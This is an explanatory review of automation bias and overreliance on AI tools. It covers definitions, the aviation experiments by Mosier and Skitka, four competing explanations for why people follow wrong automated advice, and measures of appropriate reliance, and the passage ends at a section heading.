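# Automation bias and overreliance on AI tools: what the terms mean and how to test them

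## What automation bias and overreliance mean

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated tool's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the 1990s, mainly in aircraft cockpits, and researchers now also apply the term to the use of medical software, chatbots and other AI systems. Overreliance is a related but looser term for using or following a tool more than one should.

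In a typical case, pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays close to those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five other indicators besides the cockpit's alerting computer. During the flight, the computer falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

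The pilots made a commission error by acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a pilot might let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter is in plain view. Chatbot users can make both errors. A tenant who asks a chatbot to summarise a lease may act on a clause that the chatbot invented, or overlook a penalty that the summary left out.

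An error of either kind does not by itself prove automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that the term applies only when the user had evidence against the tool within reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but has simply received bad information if nothing does. They also exclude mistakes people make under an unreasonable workload. They then distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows of it and follows the tool anyway. An observer who sees only the action cannot tell the two apart, because the action is the same. Whether evidence was within reach is easy to judge in a cockpit, where the gauges are beside the screen. With a chatbot, the evidence may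 take one web search or an afternoon in a library to find, and the definition leaves open how accessible it must be.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known failure rate warrants, whether or not an error occurs. An operator who ignores the gauges of a fault-prone plant for an hour is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. But someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may not be complacent.

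Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the tool will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the tool's output. Overreliance is more reliance than a stated standard allows, and underreliance is less than the standard requires. Any claim of overreliance or underreliance therefore has to include the standard. A driver who follows a navigation app into a traffic jam has relied on it too much if the standard is that day's journey, but perhaps not if the standard is the average journey over a year.

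### Where the terms come from

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the work that automation leaves to human operators, mainly in industrial process plants. Designers there automated whatever they could and left the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate, along with the duty of watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Some accounts wrongly credit Bainbridge with coining "automation bias", a phrase that does not appear in her paper.

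Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. She concluded that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Sometimes effective monitoring is impossible in principle. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

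All this resembles complacency, but Bainbridge attributed the problem to the design of the work, while the later term refers to a fault in how the person handles evidence. She also cites an experiment that showed the opposite problem. Operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

The word "bias" came from experiments on pilots. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and co-workers simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Over the following years Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran a joint programme of such studies. In *Automation*, a final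 report to NASA, Skitka wrote of phenomena that "we have been referring to as" automation bias, and cited the group's publications on it from 1994 onwards. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers still described it as recently documented.

A 1998 definition of automation bias covered omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. This builds a cause into the term. Anyone who suspects a different cause, such as excessive trust in machines, would have to dispute the definition before testing the idea. A definition that compares the weight people give the output with the weight the evidence supports leaves the cause open.

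In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a reason to be wary of people's own explanations of why they followed a tool.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" to mean excessive reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have served people better than manual methods. In their account, disuse comes from too little trust, when operators believe a system is less reliable than it is. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat the two terms as equivalent to overreliance and underreliance. Other researchers have since documented a form of disuse called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err avoid it even though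 it outperforms human judgement. The distinction matters in practice because a warning can reduce misuse but increase disuse by making people ignore good advice, and a count of commission errors alone would make that warning look successful.

### The 1999 flight-simulation experiment

People who miss something while using an automated aid might have missed it without the aid, so the misses alone are little evidence of automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) therefore compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

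Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Most of their attention went to a tracking task, in which they used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. At the same time, they had to watch a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a red or blue marker on the map, they had to press the button of that colour. If one gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge, and if three did so together, they had to press a reset button. The eight flights included 100 events that required a response: 22 markers, 56 single gauges and 22 resets.

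Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The other half had only the gauges and the map, and the experimenters never mentioned an aid to them.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, making it 88% reliable overall. It gave no prompt on six, which created six chances for an omission error. On the other six, it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted, which created six chances for a commission error.

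| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no comparison possible |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The omission result is the best supported. Both groups faced the same six unannounced events with the same accurate instruments, and only the students with an aid missed many of them. General inattention would have caused misses in both groups. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the participant did not respond at all, so wrong button presses do not inflate the figure.

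The commission result has no such control, because a person without an aid has no wrong directive to follow. The closest baseline is the 25% of pilots who shut down the wrong engine with a traditional checklist in 1992, but that was a different task with different people. Still, the behaviour was widespread in the aided group, where only one participant followed none of the six wrong directives and nearly half followed at least five.

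In discussing the results, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the averages imply 59%. The 65% figure is the rate at which participants followed wrong directives.

Across all 100 events, the aided students scored about five points higher than the unaided students, a result in the table's bottom row that retellings often omit. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which was clearly true on the unannounced events. But the aided students gained roughly eleven correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it failed, so they benefited from the aid overall while showing automation bias in the same hour. They could have done better still by using its prompts and checking each one against the gauges, though each check would have taken attention away from the tracking task.

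The participants were students earning course credit on an unfamiliar task, and their aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, a rate no airline would accept. The percentages therefore do not carry over to working pilots, let alone to people using chatbots. But the group found the same pattern in its own follow-up with 144 students, who averaged 1.85 out of six possible omission errors and 3.25 out of six possible commission errors. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either average.

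### Trust and reliance come apart

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they judged that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. They also correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. Yet when the aid and the gauges disagreed, they followed the aid about two times in three. They seem to have relied on the aid more than their trust in it justified, rather than trusted it too much.

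Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka describes the opposite relation in her commentary, but the correlations in her table are negative. The correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour between students.

Trust without reliance is more common. A pilot who fully trusts the autopilot may switch it off on a clear day to keep in practice. Aviation Today said this habit would probably improve monitoring at other times. Bainbridge knew of a plant where night-shift operators would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people who may have to take over in an emergency. She does not say whether the operators trusted the automatic controls, so the pilot is the clearer example.

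Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the desire to save time, lighten the workload or avoid risk affects whether people use a system, as does curiosity about what it can do. None of these is a belief about the system's accuracy, so a survey in which people report little trust in chatbots is weak evidence that they check what chatbots tell them. High trust doesn't show overreliance either, since the trust may be justified.

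Company documents often blur the line between attitude and behaviour. *Unmitigated?*, a 2026 survey of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Salesforce as defining automation bias in terms of users who "overly trust AI outputs without critical analysis", which includes both.

### Current definitions and where they disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues insist that overreliance is a behaviour and trust an attitude. They report that overreliance is commonly defined as either adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. They also distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence for policymakers, mainly uses the older term, automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely too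 much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It covers both missed problems and wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues write that researchers often describe overreliance in terms of commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. This description gives less attention to problems that people miss because the system didn't flag them.

Definitions of overreliance differ on whether the AI's output has to be wrong. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a drug dose and copies the answer without looking it up, and the answer is correct. Microsoft's guidance, as quoted in *Unmitigated?*, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs, so the nurse has not overrelied. The survey's own category requires emotional or material dependence on AI, which a single copied dose does not show.

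Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance in more than one way in the same paper. They list measurable failures of judgement or oversight among the points on which definitions converge. But when they counted cases of overreliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents, they defined it as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. By that definition the nurse overrelied, whether or not the answer was right. For open-ended uses of chatbots, they propose that overreliance means relying on the system and not achieving the desired outcome. By that criterion, whether the nurse overrelied in accepting a correct dose depends on whether the patient recovers, although the nurse did the same thing in both cases.

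If the definition of overreliance requires an error, experimenters can measure it by counting errors. But whether someone is overreliant then depends partly on luck, because a person who never checks the tool's answers doesn't qualify until the tool gives a wrong one. A definition that doesn't require an error avoids this problem, but researchers then have to decide how much checking is adequate, which depends on how often the tool fails and how serious its failures are.

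Researchers also disagree about whether overreliance is intentional. Ibrahim and colleagues call it "typically unintentional", meaning that it happens without any wish to offload responsibility. Some of Skitka's results fit this. In the follow-up with 144 students, those told that they must verify every directive against the instruments followed wrong directives about as often as those told only that they could. Explaining omission and commission errors to participants did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, as one would expect if people had been making them without realizing it.

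Other reliance on AI looks more like a choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may hand work to AI because it is convenient and practical. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Effort may have mattered because some participants did not look hard enough to see the mistake, or because some saw it and let it stand.

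Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as "typically" unintended, which leaves room to include people who knowingly let a mistake stand. There is good reason to include them, since a definition that required overreliance to be unintended would leave them out however bad the resulting data. For example, an annotator paid by the item may serve their own income best by accepting the tool's doubtful labels, even though this is far too much reliance for whoever has to use the labels.

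## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Psychologists have offered four explanations for why people accept a tool's wrong suggestions. People may be busy with another task and never look at the evidence. They may use the suggestion as a mental shortcut and stop thinking. Their trust may be miscalibrated, so that they examine the evidence and still believe the tool over it. Or they may decide that checking isn't worth the time. The differences matter in practice because telling people how often a tool fails should help if they trust it too much, but will do little if they are too busy to look.

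Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from the past decade with 19,774 participants in all. The experimenters most often measured automation bias by counting how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, so in this literature overreliance usually means following wrong advice. The review is a limited guide to causes because it describes results study by study without pooling them, leaves out conference papers and preprints, and takes 9,000 of its participants from one study of aircraft identification. It also treats automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, although some explanations fit one better than the other.

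### Attention drawn elsewhere

Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single model of both based on attention. The model applies most clearly to operators handling several tasks at once. Because the tool usually does its task well, the operator checks it less often and spends the time on the manual tasks, and so is looking elsewhere when the tool eventually fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

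The attention account explains omission errors more easily than commission errors. Someone who follows a wrong directive has read it, so the account explains the error only if they had no attention left for the instruments.

The 1999 flight simulation provides a rough test of the attention account. If the monitoring aid had let students shift their attention to the joystick, they should have tracked their target better than students without an aid. Skitka found that the aided students missed more on the gauges, but there was no significant difference in tracking, and both groups rated the work as equally difficult. This result does not support the attention account, although a small gain in tracking could have gone undetected with only 80 participants.

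Automation bias also occurs without a second task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people whose only task was reading scans or electrocardiograms. In a 2017 experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated computer system. Even in the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students had looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistakes.

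Holding people accountable can change what they attend to. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues made some participants accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, others for their tracking, and the rest for nothing. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission than those accountable only for tracking or for nothing.

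This result fits the attention explanation, since pressure to do well with the joystick doesn't give people a reason to watch the gauges. But people who expect to answer for their accuracy also have a reason to think harder and more to lose from a mistake, so the experiment supports the shortcut and cost explanations about as well as the attention explanation.

Other experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that assigning accountability to "glass-cockpit" pilots did not significantly change their performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed the difference.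 In 2023, Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates from an AI dashboard. Stressing the participants' responsibility did not significantly affect how thoroughly they checked the dashboard.

Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. They base this on the dashboard experiment and the opinion of an earlier review. That basis is thin, since both experiments with students support accountability. Telling people they are responsible may have less effect than making them expect to justify a particular decision.

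The evidence on workload is more consistent. Romeo and Conti list high workload, time pressure and task complexity among the factors that reinforce overreliance. One study they cite recorded brain activity in 23 people classifying images, and linked the extra strain of difficult decisions to greater reliance on the AI. But in another, 40 people under high load still monitored an alerting system effectively. Workload is also a poor way to distinguish the attention account from the others, because a busy person has more reason to take shortcuts, and each check takes time and effort needed for other work.

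### A mental shortcut

The shortcut account draws on what psychologists call the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, that people tend to spend as little mental effort as they can. When a tool supplies an answer, the person uses it and either stops searching through the evidence early or never starts. This can happen even when nothing else competes for the person's attention.

Such a person treats the machine as an authority without necessarily believing that it is one. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that Skitka's group attributed automation bias to the limits of human information processing, not to a belief in the machine's superior authority. In the 2000 experiment, people who believed that computers make better decisions made more commission errors, but the relation was weak. It had been strong in the group's earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to see. Skitka's group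 took this to mean that beliefs about the machine matter most when the evidence is already in view, while effort and vigilance matter more when people have to find it.

Advice can also seem more authoritative just because it is labeled as coming from a computer. In 1998 Dijkstra and colleagues gave 84 students identical reasoning and attributed it either to a computer expert system or to a human adviser. The students considered it more objective and rational when they thought it came from the computer. A chatbot's fluent wording might have a similar effect.

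If people accept advice because they stop thinking too soon, making them think first should help. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance. They asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in a nutrition task, under six conditions:

- People decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer.
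- People saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.
- People had to wait before the suggestion appeared.
- The AI gave an explanation with its suggestion.
- The AI showed how uncertain it was.
- People had no AI help.

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs followed it significantly less often than people shown simpler displays of explanations or uncertainty. The two groups did about equally well when it was right. Romeo and Conti report these results for the three forcing designs as a group, so it is hard to tell how much deciding first contributed. Participants liked and trusted the forcing designs less because they took more effort, and people who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from them.

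The result counts against the explanation that people over-rely on AI only because they trust it, since a delay gives them no new information about the AI's accuracy. It fits better with the explanation that people accept AI answers to save time, because someone who has to wait anyway saves less time by accepting an answer quickly.

Later experiments have partly supported deciding first. In two 2024 studies by Agudo and colleagues, with 80 and 160 participants, people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But in a 2023 study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, Cabitza and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy, even though wrong answers then had more influence. Some doctors who decided first became too ready to trust the AI later,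 after it had agreed with them. Others held on to their own judgement when it contradicted them, so deciding first can replace some misuse with disuse.

Three studies in the review found no automation bias. The largest, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, included experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants who made decisions about teachers' employment. Participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Studies of 124 police officers and of mental health diagnosis likewise found that people favoured recommendations that matched their existing views. These results are hard to explain with the shortcut account, since someone who had stopped thinking would also accept advice they disagreed with. Romeo and Conti reply that other professionals rely on AI advice despite their stated reluctance. Radiologists in a 2021 study rated advice lower when it came from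 an AI, yet still relied on it.

### Miscalibrated trust

On the trust account, a person estimates the tool's reliability from its reputation or from experience with it. If the estimate is too high, the person gives the tool too much weight whenever it conflicts with other evidence, and so sides with it too often.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the overtrust and shortcut accounts differ mainly in how well they explain the strong form of automation bias, in which a person knows of contradicting evidence and follows the tool anyway. A shortcut explains the weak form but does not easily explain the strong form, while overtrust can explain both. The two accounts are not always clearly separate. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves described complacency and automation bias as responses to overtrust, and noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors misjudge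 the contradicting information or neglect it.

People's trust in an automated aid does not always match how well it has performed. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to do far better than a human helper. The experimenters then told them that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had themselves. Even so, participants trusted the aid more when they were given an explanation of why it might err.

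The clearest experiment on how people treat evidence they have already seen is a cooperation game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran with 319 people in 2024. Players studied a partner's past choices and judged whether the partner would cooperate. In the fourth of six rounds, they also received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Among players who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when the AI advised it. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had already looked at the evidence and reached a view, so neither distraction nor a failure to look for evidence explains the change. Whether too many players followed the AI depends on how good they had reason to think its advice was.

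Specialists do this too, though less often. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. The change improved 29 of these estimates, but in the other 38, about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more common.

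One objection is that the pathologists may have been unsure of themselves, which would make deferring to the AI reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the tool can do, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who doubts their own judgement that an applicant is creditworthy and defers to an AI known to have been trained on too few applicants of that kind. The officer ignores a specific reason to distrust the AI. As far as the study shows, the pathologists had no comparable warning, and 29 of their 67 changes were improvements, so the case that they overtrusted the AI is weaker.

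#### An experiment with explanations

Showing people how an AI reached its answer is one way to change their trust in it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI model gave recommendations, and the researchers recorded when people changed their initial answers. The model was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half of its recommendations were wrong. They showed 102 participants how each feature of the car had affected the model's answer, while the other 98 saw only the recommendation. Neither group learned how well they were doing.

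After the task, participants rated the AI. Those who had seen explanations found it more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome, and higher ratings of each were associated with more harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one. In the researchers' statistical model, transparency's indirect effects through these two ratings added up to 0.428. Its direct effect was −0.255, meaning fewer harmful changes, so its total effect was 0.173, meaning more harmful changes overall.

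Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage automation bias by increasing trust and shifting responsibility to the AI, but their data support a weaker claim. Although they assigned explanations at random, people rated transparency and trust afterwards, and may have rated the AI more highly because they had just followed it. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Perceived transparency had almost the same total association with helpful changes (0.174) as with harmful ones, so people who found the AI transparent seem to have relied on it more whether it was right or wrong.

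Other attempts to change trust have also had mixed results. In a 2022 study of 116 people, Nourani and colleagues varied whether participants saw an AI's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Adding explanations did not correct either impression. In 2025 Tatasciore and Loft gave students feedback meant to calibrate their trust, but it did not help.

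Romeo and Conti find that trust is central to overreliance but does not fully explain it. In a study of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. The results of the 1999 flight simulation are harder to reconcile with overtrust, because the students in it underestimated the aid's accuracy and still followed its wrong directives.

#### Deference without an error

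Jovchevski and colleagues argue that something can go wrong when a person defers to a tool, even if the tool turns out to be right. They describe a radiologist whose system labels a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both familiar warning signs. The radiologist judges that the nodule is probably not benign but discharges the patient anyway because the system seems more authoritative.

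The first objection concerns autonomy. The radiologist acts against a judgement they actually hold, and so fails to govern their own action. The second concerns the radiologist's duty to the patient to justify the decision by reasons that bear on the case, such as the shape of the nodule. "The system is usually right" is a reason about the system, not about the case. Hospitals and armies keep a human in such decisions so that someone will weigh the particular case, and a person who defers despite contrary evidence fails to do that. Both objections apply whether or not the nodule is malignant.

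Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument about autonomy. A radiologist who is unsure and has good reason to believe the system is more accurate can defer to it without being inconsistent. The researchers reply that people who keep deferring as errors mount may have lost the capacity to revise their beliefs. This reply applies better to a long pattern of deference than to a single decision.

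The argument about duty depends on whether a system's track record is a reason to accept its verdict in a particular case. If the system were right about 99% of nodules like this one and the radiologist about 80%, its verdict would be strong evidence about this nodule, and many patients would want the radiologist to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably does much better than people and they cannot reasonably check it. They hold that in high-stakes cases a good record is not enough on its own, and that the person must still reflect on the decision. A radiologist who reflected and then followed the system would meet this requirement.

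### Weighing the cost of checking

On the cost account, people accept unchecked advice because they expect a check to cost more than it saves. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a tool misreads one invoice in 20, a check catches four errors in five, and each error costs £50. The expected saving from a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × £50, or £2, so a clerk should check only if the time it takes costs less than that. The account requires only that people respond to these quantities roughly as if they had done this sum before each invoice.

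In the formula, trust is the person's estimate of *p*, so someone who trusts the tool too much will also check too little. Only the cost account predicts that reliance should change with *c* and *L* even when the person's view of the tool stays the same.

The cost account also holds that the loss that matters is the one that falls on the person deciding. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software especially reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of a system called NarxCare may likewise risk their reputation or even their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues classify such deference as a product of institutions, not as automation bias. The cost account explains it in the same way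 as any other decision to accept advice, except that disagreeing carries an added penalty.

In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost account with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help. Mazes suit this test because people can check a proposed route by tracing it, and larger mazes take more work to check. They found that explanations can reduce overreliance, again meaning following wrong advice, but only under certain conditions. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, people valued easy explanations more when the task was hard. The formula implies this result, since a simple explanation saves little effort on a maze that anyone can solve at a glance.

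Other research on explanations has been less encouraging. Romeo and Conti report that most of the explanations tested did not help people notice wrong recommendations and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. In a 2021 study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a 2024 personnel selection study of 1,403 people, complex explanations increased mental load and were hard to use.

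The cost account could reconcile these findings. An explanation makes checking easier only if it helps the reader see whether the answer is right. A route drawn through a maze helps because the reader can see where it crosses a wall. A list of the features that led a model to value a car above $15,000 does not show the car's real price. An explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that this can give users unjustified confidence. Both kinds of explanation give the reader more to read without helping them find the error.

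Expertise fits the same pattern, because a specialist can check an answer faster. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong AI assessments of mammograms. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. But experts may also be more confident, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of faster checking. The data labellers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are better evidence, because they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more effort.

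### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. A distracted operator may also trust the tool too much, and a mental shortcut may be a habit that someone formed because checking was rarely worth the effort. Experimenters can still distinguish the explanations by changing one condition at a time and measuring how often people follow wrong advice.

Making a tool's output easier to check is among the most useful changes to test. It should reduce overreliance a great deal if people weigh the effort of checking, but much less if they have seen the contradicting evidence and trust the tool regardless. The maze experiments support the effort explanation, while the cooperation game shows that some people follow an AI against evidence they have already examined, when checking takes no further effort.

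Raising the stakes should also show whether people skip checks because checking is not worth the effort or because they trust the tool, since a larger potential loss makes a check more valuable without making the tool more reliable. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias. In one of their studies, people in a high-risk condition trusted an alerting system more, and research on product recommendations has found overreliance even in trivial choices. These findings count only weakly against the effort explanation, because participants in a simulation do not bear the simulated losses.

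Showing people the tool's failures should reduce errors most when overtrust is the cause. In the dashboard experiment, people who learned that the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, as both the trust and cost accounts predict. Students in the flight simulation still followed the aid despite a general warning, which fits the shortcut or divided-attention account better. Every account except trust predicts more errors when workload increases, so adding workload can help rule out trust but can't distinguish among the other accounts.

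For each explanation, the table gives the expected change in how often people follow wrong advice or miss what the tool fails to flag, if that explanation alone applied.

| Explanation | Stakes rise | Checking gets cheaper | People see the tool's failures | Workload grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drawn elsewhere | Fewer errors only if people move their attention to the automated task | Fewer errors if a check takes less time away from other tasks | Little change while other tasks still compete | More errors, especially omissions |
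| Mental shortcut | Fewer errors if the stakes make people stop and think | Little change unless the design prompts a check | Little change unless the reminder comes at the moment of decision | More errors |
| Miscalibrated trust | No change | Little change if people discount what they find | Fewer errors, with a risk of rejecting good advice | No direct change |
| Cost of checking | Fewer errors if the person deciding bears the loss | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, because a check is more likely to pay | More errors, because time is scarcer |

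## Deciding how much reliance is too much

A shopkeeper checks a banknote with a detector that is right 99 times in 100. The detector passes the note, which looks and feels normal, so the shopkeeper accepts it, but it is forged. The shopkeeper followed wrong advice but acted reasonably, because there was no sign of a forgery. If the paper had felt waxy, accepting the note would have been careless. A shopkeeper who refuses every tenth note on a whim will sometimes be correct to refuse one, but only by chance.

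*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. An outcome grade depends on whether the advice proved right. A strategy grade depends on whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. The first shopkeeper fails by outcome but passes by strategy. Grading by strategy also requires deciding which information counts. The detector's record alone justifies accepting every note it passes, but the standard is stricter if the shopkeeper is also expected to consider the feel of the paper.

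The two grades match only if people can always tell good advice from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide an AI's errors into systematic ones, which people may learn to recognise, and random ones, which nobody can recognise. They write that if all the errors are random, people should always follow an AI that performs better than they do on average and never follow one that performs worse. They cite an example from earlier research in which automation is right 99% of the time and people are right 50% of the time. Always following the automation is then appropriate, even though it means accepting all its errors. Most measures of reliance nevertheless grade by outcome.

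### One hundred cases

Suppose a person judges 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, the person answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own. Most of the measures below require this order. The person's first answer is right in 70 cases and the AI's answer is right in 85. These answers agree in 69 cases and disagree in 31, and the person changes an answer only when the AI disagrees.

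The last three columns of the table follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which sorts the measures researchers use into a traditional view, an appropriateness view and a dominance view.

| Person at first | AI | Person at the end | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 62 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
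| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

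The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final answer. Its usual measure of overreliance is

*acceptance of wrong advice* = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given = 13/15, or 87%.

This measure includes errors that the person would have made without the AI, because in 7 of the 13 cases the person had already chosen the same wrong answer alone. The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, has a similar fault. It is 95 out of 100 here, but in 69 cases the person's answer already matched the AI's before they saw any advice.

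Many researchers state the traditional ideal as following advice if and only if it is right. In a task with two options, people meet this ideal in exactly the cases they answer correctly. The share of cases that meet it therefore equals final accuracy, which is 84 out of 100 here.

An appropriate-reliance score can rise even if people get no better at judging advice, because people who simply follow more advice score higher as long as most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The explanations' effect on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

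### Counting only the disagreements

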